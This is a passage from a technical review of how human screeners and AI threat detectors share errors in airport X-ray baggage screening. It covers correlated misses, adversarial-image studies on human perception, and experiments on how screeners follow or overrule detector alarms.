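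If that holds for baggage, adding a second detector may be less effective than adding a screener who misses more threats. Suppose an airport has a detector that misses 4% of threats and adds another with the same miss rate. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, both detectors miss 2.8% of threats. If the airport instead adds a screener who misses 10% of threats, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first detector's, both miss 2.2%.

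Images altered to fool software are a separate case, and the evidence on them conflicts. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often work out which wrong label a machine will give such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this result. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak, depended on details such as which answers people could choose from, and fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for these details. Google DeepMind (2024) nevertheless found that alterations designed to fool machines systematically shift people's judgements under controlled conditions.

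These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different things. Someone who can guess a machine's wrong answer from a short list wouldn't necessarily make that mistake unprompted, and a small systematic shift in judgement doesn't have to produce many errors. None of the three findings shows how often a person and a machine both misclassify the same altered image, which checkpoint operators would need to know.

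### When a second judge of a different kind helps

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much human and machine errors overlap and worked out when the overlap is low enough for the two to make a good pair. They had 145 people and five neural networks classify 4,800 noisy photographs into 16 categories, with at least six human judgements for each image. Some photographs were misclassified by nearly all the people but almost none of the networks, and for others the reverse was true, even when the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

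They then modelled each judge's evidence as a bell curve, much as signal detection theory does, and let the evidence of two judges be correlated. If d_H and d_M are the sensitivities of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their evidence, then the sensitivity of the pair, with each judge weighted in the best possible way, is

d_pair = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρd_Hd_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

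For two equally good judges, this simplifies to d√[2 / (1 + ρ)]. With ρ at 0.4, about what the study found for a human and a machine, the pair's sensitivity is 20% higher than one judge's. For two people, ρ was about 0.7, which gives a gain of only 8%.

Steyvers and colleagues count a human and a machine as complementary only if the mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a stricter test than beating either judge alone. A mixed pair passes only when the human and the machine are about equally good. With the correlations they used for their predictions (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines), the formula requires the machine's sensitivity to be between about 79% and 139% of the human's. AlexNet, their weakest network, sometimes fell outside this range, and a person then did better paired with another person.

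In Huang and colleagues' data, the detector's d′ is 88% of the screeners', and about 99% on the measure that allows for unequal spreads, so routine traffic seems to be within the range. If a deliberate disturbance lowered the detector's d′ from 2.61 to 2.08, the level of the most accurate detector on Gaus and colleagues' adversarial set, and the screeners kept their routine d′ of 2.96, the ratio would fall to 70%. That is outside the range, so an airport would gain more from a second screener than from the detector. If the disturbance also hurt the screeners' accuracy, the ratio might stay about the same, but screeners and detector would probably make more of the same errors.

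The ρ in this formula describes how strongly the two judges' evidence is correlated, including on images that both get right. It differs from the r in the formula for joint misses and is usually higher. If a screener misses 10% of threats and a detector misses 4%, a ρ of 0.4 means that both miss about 1.3%, which corresponds to an r of only 0.15. For the airport's harmless bags, an r of 0.11 converts to a ρ of about 0.28. Screeners and detectors may therefore be somewhat more alike than the tiny kappa suggests, with a similarity not very far from that between the people and networks that classified photographs.

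If ρ were also 0.28 for threats, the best possible weighting would raise d′ at the airport from the screeners' 2.96 to about 3.5. Neither Reject-priority nor Clear-priority is guaranteed to gain that much, because a yes or no leaves out how sure each judge was. In the photograph experiment, human-machine pairs were right about the noisiest images 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both judges' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes. The machine's confidence helped most, but accuracy also improved when people rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, which a checkpoint could easily ask screeners to do.

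Even then, it can be hard to decide whether to believe the human or the machine when they disagree. In the oversight tasks of Shi and colleagues, committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and one of the AI models was right 65.3% of the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The team tested 260 setups for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly using confidence scores. Even with the best-performing method for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

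Human and machine errors may also become less independent once people see the machine's answer. When Shi and colleagues gave their raters AI assistance, the raters' errors overlapped more with the model's. Errors could therefore overlap more in a lane that shows screeners the alarms than they did in Huang and colleagues' data.

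## Why the same objects can mislead people and machines

At the airport that Huang and colleagues studied, screeners and a detector both stopped the same harmless bags about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The screeners hadn't seen the detector's output, so it can't have caused the overlap. The shared errors probably come from the images themselves or from how people and software learn to read them.

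People and software may misclassify the same objects because the image lacks the information needed to identify them, because some images are harder than others, because both rely on the same cues, or because both learned from the same familiar examples. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies.

### Too little information in the image

If a harmless bag and a bag with a threat produced identical images, no screener or detector could tell them apart, however well trained. Partial losses of information are more common. Overlapping items can obscure each other, and a region too dense for any X-rays to pass through appears black, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains.

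A screener can see that a black region is missing detail and send the bag for a search. An image with heavy overlap can look complete, so the screener may not notice that anything is missing.

The airport data suggest that the images held enough information to avoid most errors. This must usually have been true for the 1,179 threats that only one of the two judges caught, although a judge can stop the right bag for the wrong reason. The security expert also used the same kind of image to judge the 479 shared false alarms harmless.

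Information missing from the image would matter most for threats that both the screener and the machine missed, which the published table leaves out. An airport could check for this problem with covert tests, since it knows what is in those bags. It would show an expert the image of each threat that both missed, say that a threat was present, and allow unlimited time. If the expert still couldn't find the threat, the airport would need a CT scan, another view or a hand search. If the expert found it at once, the problem would lie with the screener and the machine.

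### Some images are harder than others

A screener and a detector can miss the same threats much more often than expected just because some threats are hard for both. Suppose 90% of threats are easy and 10% are hard. Suppose also that the screener and the detector have the same miss rate as each other on each kind, and that their errors are independent within each kind.

| Threats | Share of all threats | Each judge misses | Both miss |
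|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

About 36 of every 1,000 threats get past both judges, even though neither judge influences the other, and nearly all of those threats are hard. Multiplying the overall miss rate of 7.8% by itself would give an expected rate of only 0.6%, or about six threats in 1,000.

When two judges find the same threats equally hard, the covariance in Strigini and colleagues' formula is simply the variance of the miss rate across threats:

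P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across threats

In the example, the square of the overall miss rate is 0.006 and the variance is 0.030, so most joint misses come from the variation in miss rates between threats. If both judges stopped missing easy threats, their overall miss rates would fall from 7.8% to 6%, but the share of threats that get past both would stay at about 3.6%.

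The same threats must also be hard for both the screener and the detector. If one tenth of the threats were hard for the screener and a different tenth were hard for the detector, each would still miss 7.8% of threats, but only about 0.3% would get past both, less than the 0.6% expected if their misses were independent.

Some evidence suggests that images that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Screeners failed far more often in the covert tests that a European airport rated hardest, and all ten detectors in Cani and colleagues' comparison did worst on deliberately hidden items. Differences in difficulty could also explain the false alarms that screeners and the detector shared at the airport. In a hypothetical case, a tenth of harmless bags look suspicious. Screeners stop 20% of these and 3.2% of the rest, while the detector stops 76% and 13.4% respectively. If their errors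 are independent within each group, they would wrongly stop about 480 of the same bags, almost exactly the number Huang and colleagues counted.

Many other invented splits would fit just as well. Calling an image hard because both judges got it wrong also explains nothing. The explanation needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's answers, such as the estimates from image-analysis software developed by Adrian Schwaninger's group. Those estimates predict how well people do, and it would be useful to test whether they also predict which threats a detector misses.

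### Similar cues

People and software can make the same mistake if both rely on the same feature, such as an object's outline, even if they otherwise work differently. A harmless object with the outline of a threat could then cause both to raise a false alarm, as the imitation objects probably did for Gaus and colleagues' detectors.

People and networks often rely on different features to classify ordinary photographs. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People call them cats, but many networks classify them as elephants. But when researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the category, those networks classified the cat-elephant pictures by shape.

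People and software may interpret X-ray images more similarly than they interpret photographs. The beam passes through surfaces, so the image mainly shows outlines, density and material, and software has less surface texture to learn from. This is a guess based on how the images form, and X-ray images could still contain fine patterns that software uses and people ignore.

The newest evidence on photograph-like images suggests that people and networks overlap only to a limited extent in the cues they use, even when the networks have been hardened by training on images altered to fool them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four hardened networks and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four gave conflicting labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. They mostly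 agreed with one another, and the majority view of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each network matched people's choices only 49–51% of the time.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because people had to choose between the labels of two networks that always disagreed. Every choice matched exactly one of the two, so the four networks' agreement with people had to average about 50%. The informative finding is that people didn't consistently side with any of the networks, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

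Reznik and colleagues also ran 17 other hardened networks that they had not used to generate the pictures. Those networks matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. People and hardened networks seem to share some cues, but people share considerably more with each other.

### The same familiar examples

Ordinary X-ray detectors are limited to the threat categories in their training images, as *STING-BEE* (2025) points out. That paper also tried general multimodal models, which had little exposure to X-ray images. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro found no threats in two example scans that contained them, and LLaVA-NeXT described baggage images as medical scans. (All three are now old models.)

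Screeners get some of their practice from threat image projection, which shows them images of threats from a stored library, much as a detector trains on a labelled collection. If the library and the collection contain the same standard items, neither the screener nor the detector learns much about unusual ones.

But screeners know about far more objects than the library holds, and they can stop a bag because they don't recognise something in it. A standard detector has no category for unrecognised objects. At the airport Huang and colleagues studied, where only the screeners stopped bags for rare items such as knives, the gap in the software's training made its errors less like the screeners'.

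Limited experience causes screeners and detectors to make the same errors only when both lack experience with the same items. An airport could reduce that risk by training its screeners on items that the detector's developer didn't use, but it would first need to know which items the developer used.

### Showing people images made to fool machines

A more direct way to look for shared weaknesses is to show people images altered to fool a network. If the alterations don't affect people at all, the weakness is probably specific to the network.

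In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Flashes of random black and white followed each photograph, and the person then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Some photographs were unaltered. Others had a faint pattern designed to make neural networks choose the wrong category, and a control set had the same kind of pattern upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

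People made more mistakes with the working pattern than with either the unaltered photographs or the upside-down pattern. The upside-down pattern served as a control because any pattern laid over a photograph might make it harder to see. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the working pattern than with unaltered photographs, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down pattern.

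In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane, for example, with a pattern that pushed networks towards "dog", and be offered only "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they chose the category that the pattern favoured, so the pattern did more than add noise. Without a time limit, though, typical images from the experiment didn't fool people.

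*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the rise in errors from brief viewing at 4–9 percentage points over the control, apparently from the same 38 people. It also reports three new experiments with no time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants looked at two nearly identical versions of a photograph, then answered a question such as which version was more like a cat. In one experiment, neither version showed a cat, but the researchers had altered one to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

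People chose the version that networks favoured slightly more often than chance, roughly 53–57% of the time on average. In one experiment with the faintest alterations, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose that version 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Participants usually felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly, according to Google DeepMind's report on the study, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

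The study also offers some support for the idea of shared cues. Alterations from one type of network affected participants more than those from another, and the more effective alterations followed the edges of objects more closely. Across individual pictures, however, edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16). Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, because alterations from networks with quite different designs affected people in the same direction.

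In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested whether people can guess a machine's mistakes. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, participants saw an image that a network had misclassified and guessed which label it had assigned. One set contained 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Choosing between the network's label and one random label, people picked the network's label 74% of the time.

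In the most realistic version of the experiment, the researchers asked people "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, without mentioning a machine. By their count, 90% of people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify images.

### How much do people and machines really agree?

The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on just two of the 48 images, as Marin Dujmović and colleagues pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Half of those who matched it on one image also counted. By this standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network.

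On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images. A few of the 48 patterns resembled the object in the network's label, but for 21 of them, people agreed with the network no more often than expected by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own to find out where the remaining agreement came from:

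- They changed the wrong answers. One pattern contained an orange curve, and a network classified it as a volcano. When the other choices were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of images. When the other choices also had orange curves or similar features, agreement fell to 28.5%, with 25% expected by chance.
- They swapped the patterns for others that the network put in the same categories with equal confidence. With the patterns that looked least like the category, agreement fell below chance.
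- They compared four types of pattern. People agreed with networks at well above chance for patterns based on everyday objects, but almost not at all for patterns that networks had classified as handwritten digits.
- They made new patterns resembling television static. Networks classified them confidently as everyday objects, but people's agreement was at chance, and no single image did reliably better.
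- They picked 20 images to which several networks confidently gave the same label. When the wrong answers were plausible, people still agreed with the networks slightly less than chance would predict.

These results suggest that most of the agreement came from educated guesses. People saw an orange curve, ruled out the labels that didn't fit, and picked from the rest. The network, by contrast, picked "volcano" from 1,000 possible labels with over 99% confidence.

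Firestone, by contrast, argues that a fair comparison should separate competence (what someone or something is capable of) from performance (what it does on a particular test), a distinction borrowed from linguistics and developmental psychology. A baby who drops a toy may know that objects fall but have poor control of its hands. Similarly, a person and a network may give different answers because of the limits of human eyesight, or because they have different time limits or permitted answers, even if they process the image in similar ways.

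To compare people and machines, Firestone proposes giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each where necessary. A network that must pick one of its fixed labels can't answer "swirling black and white lines", so people should have to choose from the same labels. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but the networks they studied could not report the difference.

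An experiment on sound supports the idea that open questions can fail to reveal what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied garbled speech that a computer could understand but that people in earlier research could not write down. When the questions were easier, participants could tell the garbled speech from the same clips played backwards and could answer simple sums spoken in it.

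However, the stronger claims about images remain unsupported even when the comparison is fair. Dujmović and colleagues also limited people to a few labels, and agreement still nearly disappeared when the wrong labels were plausible. They don't accept that people's eyes are simply too weak to pick up the relevant details, because people agreed with networks on some patterns produced by the same method but not on others. Firestone himself accepts that some differences remain in a fair test. In one study he cites, nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy.

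The dispute is partly about the purpose of the comparison. A scientist who wants to know whether networks resemble human vision has good reason to remove time limits and give people and networks the same answer options. An airport needs to know which bags its screeners will stop, and that depends partly on their eyesight, the time they have and whether they can say "I'm not sure". Firestone's distinction is still useful to an airport, because a mistake caused by a hurried look or a poor display might be easier to fix than one caused by missing knowledge.

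### From a small bias to a wrong answer

In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to call one picture of an omelette cat-like, but they made few errors when they had to classify a single altered picture. In a follow-up, about 50 people classified cats and dogs with no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of pictures with stronger alterations, compared with 8.9% of control pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the alterations may have covered up useful parts of the picture.

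Sensitivity, d′, gives a sense of the gap. When people choose between two images,

d′ = √2 × z(share of expected choices)

The 52% for people gives a d′ of 0.07, and the 85.3% for the network gives 1.48. Now take the hypothetical screener who catches 90% of threats, and suppose that a disturbance lowers the evidence for every threat by 0.07 standard deviations. The hit rate would fall only to about 88.7%. If the evidence fell by 1.48, the hit rate would be about 42%. (Nobody has measured either shift on baggage images.)

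Image changes can strongly affect how people classify what they see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used hardened networks to guide changes to pictures of animals. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine categories of animal. At the strongest setting, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time. Changes of the same overall size from ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers.

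| Experiment | What people did | Result | Chance or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Classified a photograph after a brief look | 4–9 percentage points more errors than the control | Upside-down pattern |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, faintest changes | Chose the more cat-like of two versions | 52% chose as networks did | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone, two labels | Guessed the machine's label | 74% agreement | 50% |
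| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | Answered "What is this?" | 10% agreement | 2% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, strongest changes | Chose one of nine animals | 60% chose the intended wrong animal | 11% |

The strongest alterations arguably turned the picture into one of a different animal, so people were right about what they saw. Gaziv and colleagues answer that the changes were still much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. This objection matters less for security, because the correct answer depends on what is in the bag. If someone altered an image until a threat looked harmless, a screener who cleared it would have read the picture correctly but still missed the threat.

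Hardening a detector should make it more difficult to fool, but the attacks that still work may be more likely to fool the screener too. Whether this happens with X-ray images is unknown, so an airport shouldn't assume that its screeners will catch as large a share of a hardened detector's mistakes as they would of an ordinary detector's.

### From photographs to X-ray images

None of these experiments used baggage images or professional screeners. Most used photographs of animals and household objects, and the rest used digits, computer-drawn objects or abstract patterns. If the overlap between people and networks comes from the statistics of natural images, as Veerabadran and colleagues suggest, it could be weaker in X-ray images, which have artificial colours and show objects through one another.

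The networks in Liang and colleagues' TSA-funded prototype learned to find objects in ordinary photographs before they were trained on X-ray images, and screeners spend years looking at ordinary objects before they start training. This earlier learning could affect how both interpret X-ray images.

The faint alterations in these studies also changed a digital image directly, which at a checkpoint would require tampering with the scanner or its data. Objects in a bag affect the image only through absorption, so experiments on individual pixels have little relevance to the contents of bags. The experiments on shape are probably more relevant, since an outline is visible in both kinds of image.

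Viewing time is harder to compare. Screeners at the airport Huang and colleagues studied took about 21 seconds per bag, hundreds of times longer than Elsayed and colleagues' participants had for each image. But a screener divides those seconds among everything in the bag, so some objects may get only a glance. The findings from brief viewing could apply to those objects, even if they don't apply to objects the screener stops to examine.

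Screeners can also send a bag for a search when they can't decide what an object is, an option that participants in forced-choice experiments lacked. Someone who must answer "cat" or "dog" has to act on even a faint hint. For screeners, a small bias would change the decision only for bags already close to their cut-off.

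## What AI advice does to a screener's decision

An alarm leaves the X-ray image as it was, but it can change what the screener decides. Screeners may accept correct advice, overrule correct advice, or follow wrong advice. Accepting correct advice only helps if the screener would otherwise have been wrong. Overruling it can let through a threat that the detector had already found. Following wrong advice can mean searching a harmless bag or, more seriously, clearing a threat because the detector raised no alarm. (Screeners can also reject wrong advice, which is the main reason to leave the decision with them.)

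Researchers measure compliance by how often a screener says "threat" when the detector alarms, and reliance by how often the screener says "no threat" when the detector doesn't alarm. High reliance does harm only when the detector misses a threat. High compliance is good when most alarms are correct and wasteful when most are false.

Most baggage-screening experiments on AI advice come from the Swiss researchers who argue for automated decisions, so their results deserve as much attention as their recommendations.

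### Alarms in the wrong place

An explosives detector sometimes marks a harmless area in a bag that contains a gun or a knife. Huegli and colleagues tested how these miscues affect professional screeners. The paper's highlights list 115 participants, but the abstract and methods section list 112. The analysis covers 99 of them, after the researchers excluded seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data.

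Each screener judged 534 images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. The images contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, never more than one to a bag. A simulated explosives detector correctly marked 48 of the bombs (75%) and also raised 32 wrong alarms. The researchers divided the screeners into three groups, which differed only in where the wrong alarms fell:

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun or knife | Alarmed bags that contained any threat |
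|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 48 of 80 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 80 of 80 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 64 of 80 |

The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in both groups that received miscues than in the group that received only false alarms. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was weaker and less consistent. All three groups caught 90–93% of the bombs.

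The hit rate on the miscued bags may have fallen by more than eight points. Only half of the knife images in the miscues-only group had a miscue, so if the whole loss came from those images, the hit rate on them fell by about 16 points. The effect on routine traffic would be much smaller. A detector with a 7% false alarm rate, like the one in the experiment, would mark the wrong place in roughly 7% of bags with a knife, which would lower the overall hit rate for knives by about one point.

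When a detector misses a threat and marks nothing, the screener searches the image as usual, though perhaps less carefully. After a miscue, the screener may correctly dismiss the marked object and then clear the bag without searching the rest. Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues may make people stop searching. However, response times didn't differ between the groups, and showing where the screeners looked would require eye tracking.

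If the decision were automated, a miscued bag would go to a further search, but a bag with an ordinary miss would get through unless the screener spotted the threat. In the miscues-only group, every alarmed bag contained a threat, so a screener who sent all of them for further search would have been right every time.

The screeners recognised most of the wrong alarms and rated their trust in the system at only about 3 out of 7, so they were not blindly obeying the detector. The group with both kinds of error had half as many miscues as the miscues-only group but caught no more knives. Huegli and colleagues think people who saw only miscues may have learned that a wrong alarm meant there was a threat elsewhere in the bag. Screeners could not learn this at a checkpoint, where most wrong alarms fall on harmless bags.

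In an earlier experiment they cite, students searching greyscale images missed most of the knives when a miscue was present. The professionals did much better, perhaps because of their training or because colour makes threats easier to see. But about a quarter of the images in their test contained a threat, and the researchers expect miscues to do more damage when threats are rare.

### Correct alarms that screeners overrule

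An earlier experiment by Huegli and colleagues, published in 2022, measured how often each outcome occurs. It tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98. One group worked without a detector, and two worked with a simulated explosives detector, one on easier images and the other on harder ones. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs but also 34 harmless bags, so about one alarm in four was correct.

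| What the detector did | What the screener did | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked a bomb | Stopped the bag | 58% | 46% |
| Marked a bomb | Cleared the bag | 42% | 54% |
| Marked a harmless bag | Stopped the bag | 13% | 8% |
| Missed a bomb | Cleared the bag | 60% | 82% |
| Correctly raised no alarm | Stopped the bag | 9% | 3% |

Screeners were good at rejecting false alarms, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones, which was the main way bombs got through. Out of every 100 bombs in the harder images, about 40 got through because a screener rejected a correct alarm, and about 20 because neither the detector nor the screener found them.

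Advice still helped on the easier images, where screeners with the detector caught more bombs than those without it. Their false alarm rate was also nearly twice as high, so part of that gain came from being more willing to stop bags. On both sets of images, screeners with the detector caught fewer bombs than the detector would have caught alone.

Huegli and colleagues explain the results for harder images by a stronger cry-wolf effect combined with more reliance. Screeners there have trouble recognising a correct alarm while still seeing many false ones, and they can't tell when the detector has missed something. The table also fits a simpler explanation, because on harder images screeners said "threat" less often in every row, with or without an alarm and with or without a bomb. For alarmed bags, the published rates give a d′ of 1.33 on the easier images and 1.30 on the harder ones, while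 the criterion rises from 0.46 to 0.75. Most of the change therefore looks like reluctance to stop bags. (The measure that allows for unequal spreads falls from 1.06 to 0.90, so screeners probably lost some sensitivity too.)

### What makes alarms believable

To find out what makes screeners act on an alarm, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with different simulated explosives detectors. (Hügli and Huegli are the same researcher.) The rates come from CASRA's summary of the study, and the d′ values follow from them:

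| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Share of alarms that were correct | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of multi-view machines at the time | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 30% | 32% |

The first two detectors separate explosives from harmless bags equally well and differ only in their threshold, yet screeners complied much more often with the one that had fewer false alarms. The third detector is far worse than the first at separating them, but compliance was about the same. Screeners seem to respond to how often alarms are correct, which is a poor measure of how well a detector can tell bags apart.

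The last two columns match closely, but they would do so whether screeners upheld every correct alarm and dismissed every false one, or picked alarms at random and accepted them at the rate at which alarms are correct. Compliance alone can't distinguish these cases. CASRA reports that screeners upheld correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random.

The clearest sign of a problem is that advice had the least influence on the threats for which screeners most needed it. With the first detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on the explosives that people find hardest to recognise. They did much better with bombs they could recognise for themselves.

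Dismissing alarms did have one benefit, which was to limit needless stops. The first detector raised false alarms four times as often as the other two, but screeners dismissed most of these and stopped about the same share of harmless bags with all three detectors.

In the experiment, 30% of the first detector's alarms were correct, compared with about 4% at a checkpoint where 1% of images contain a simulated explosive. If compliance depends on experience with alarms, screeners at work probably overrule correct alarms more often than those in the study did.

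### When there is no alarm

Excessive reliance is harder to prove. Huegli and colleagues blame it for screeners clearing 60% and 82% of unmarked bombs in the 2022 experiment. But each screener saw only four such bombs, and no group judged the harder images without a detector. Screeners may have missed those bombs because they were hard to recognise, and would have missed them without a detector too.

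Strigini and colleagues' measure t is the screener's miss rate when the software misses a threat minus the screener's miss rate when the software marks one. It was 0.18 for the easier images and 0.28 for the harder ones. Screeners and software therefore tended to miss the same bombs, but this doesn't show that the lack of a mark caused the screeners' misses.

In the miscue experiment, by contrast, screeners found most of the bombs that the detector missed. Its detector also marked 75% of the bombs, and the three groups caught 90–93% overall. Even if they upheld every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60–72% of the unmarked bombs. Screeners can evidently keep searching when a detector raises no alarm, at least when they know how to recognise the threat.

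### Agreeing with advice without needing it

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. Participants searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives, and half of each group could use a detector. Those with the detector could turn its advice off, have it flag the whole bag, or have it draw a frame around the suspicious object. The detector was right 75% of the time. It produced false alarms and miscues, but it always gave an alert when a threat was present.

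The students were more accurate with the detector than without it. The screeners were more accurate than the students in both conditions, but the detector didn't improve the screeners' performance. The evidence that the students benefited more is weak, because the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance. The greyscale images and familiar threats may also have left the screeners little room to improve.

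The screeners followed the advice more than the students did, with compliance of 76% against 58% and reliance of 96% against 88%. The researchers suggest that screeners judge a detector's reliability better and use its advice to confirm their own decisions, while students use it as a guide.

Another possible reason is that the screeners could more often see for themselves whether an alarm was correct. A screener who would have stopped the bag anyway still counts as complying with the alarm. High compliance can therefore mean that a screener depends on the detector or is good at the job. To tell which, researchers need to know what the screener would have decided alone, either from a comparison group without advice or from a verdict recorded before the alarm appears.

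The study also can't show the dangers of relying on the detector. The detector flagged every threat, so anyone who relaxed when there was no alarm missed nothing by doing so.

Experience also mattered in an earlier study by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, who ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The detector substantially helped screeners with less than a year in the job find all kinds of explosive. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs and improved only on the harder category. The benefit of advice thus depends on the screener as well as the detector, and an airport-wide average can conceal large differences between screeners.

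### How far people fall short of ideal use

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) examined how well a person could do with a given detector by comparing people's performance with several statistical models of joint decisions. In three experiments, participants searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, with and without a text message from a detector that was right 93% of the time.

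People's performance was closest to that of the least efficient model, in which a person defers to the detector at random on half of the images. This doesn't show that people actually deferred at random.

An example shows how poor this is. Suppose a screener working alone is right on 84% of images and a detector is right on 93%. Half of the images contain a knife, each one's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, and the screener's errors are independent of the detector's.

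| How the screener uses the detector's answer | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% |
| Defers to it at random half the time | 88.5% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
| Weighs it ideally against the image | 94.6% |

The odds that this detector is right are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. The ideal screener therefore overrules it only when the image alone favours the opposite answer by more than 13 to 1. This happens rarely, so the ideal screener is less than two percentage points more accurate than one who always follows the advice. Overruling the detector too often easily cancels that gain. In this example, the screener who defers half the time makes fewer mistakes than when working alone, but more than the detector.

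Boskemper and colleagues also varied when the detector's answer appeared relative to the image, how certain participants could be about what they were looking for, and how common the knives were. None of these changes made much difference. The timing result provides no evidence that having screeners inspect the image before seeing advice is enough to make them use the advice well. The study didn't test whether recording a verdict first keeps them from following a wrong alarm.

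### False alarms on objects that look like threats

Advice is harder to use when people and software make the same errors. The best evidence is *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020), in which 120 students searched greyscale images for guns and knives with a simulated detector. For each harmless bag, the researchers chose two objects the detector could wrongly mark, one shaped somewhat like a threat and one that wasn't. All the students saw the same bags, but half saw false alarms on the threat-like objects and half saw them on the others.

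| Result | False alarms on threat-like objects | False alarms on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Criterion | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| Compliance | 79% | 70% |

(The paper's abstract gives the directions for accuracy and compliance the wrong way round, but its results section is clear.)

Students who saw the more believable false alarms were more inclined to say "threat" and worse at telling bags with threats from harmless ones. This happened even though the threat-like objects weren't very convincing, with people in a pilot study rating their plausibility at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the other objects. Imitation objects that closely resemble a threat might have a larger effect, but nobody tested that here.

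As detection software improves, its remaining false alarms may fall mostly on objects that really do look suspicious. Screeners would see fewer obviously wrong alarms but would have more trouble rejecting those that remained. Chavaillaz and colleagues call this paradoxical, because a more capable detector could make its users less accurate. At first, this would lead to unnecessary searches rather than missed threats.

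The students also underestimated the detector's reliability, by about 20 percentage points when it was right 91% of the time and by about 10 points when it was right 72% of the time. With the better detector, their average d′ was 2.48, below the detector's own 2.75, as one would expect if they overruled good advice too often.

Explaining the detector's weaknesses didn't help. Half of the students read that the software could confuse a harmless object with a threat because the two look similar. They were no more accurate than the others and took slightly longer to respond to images with a threat. This counts against the proposal to tell screeners which objects a detector handles badly, but the explanation was short and had no practice or examples, so longer training might do better.

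### Graded alarms

A plain alarm hides how sure the detector is. A graded alarm adds levels between "danger" and "safe", so that the screener can concentrate on the doubtful bags. Zhou's metro simulation, published in July 2026, compared the two. For every 100 bags, 30 of them with a threat, its most reliable detector would give these messages:

| Format | Message | Bags with the message | Share with a threat |
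|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Danger | 34 | 79% |
| Plain | Safe | 66 | 5% |
| Graded | Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Graded | Warning | 7 | 43% |
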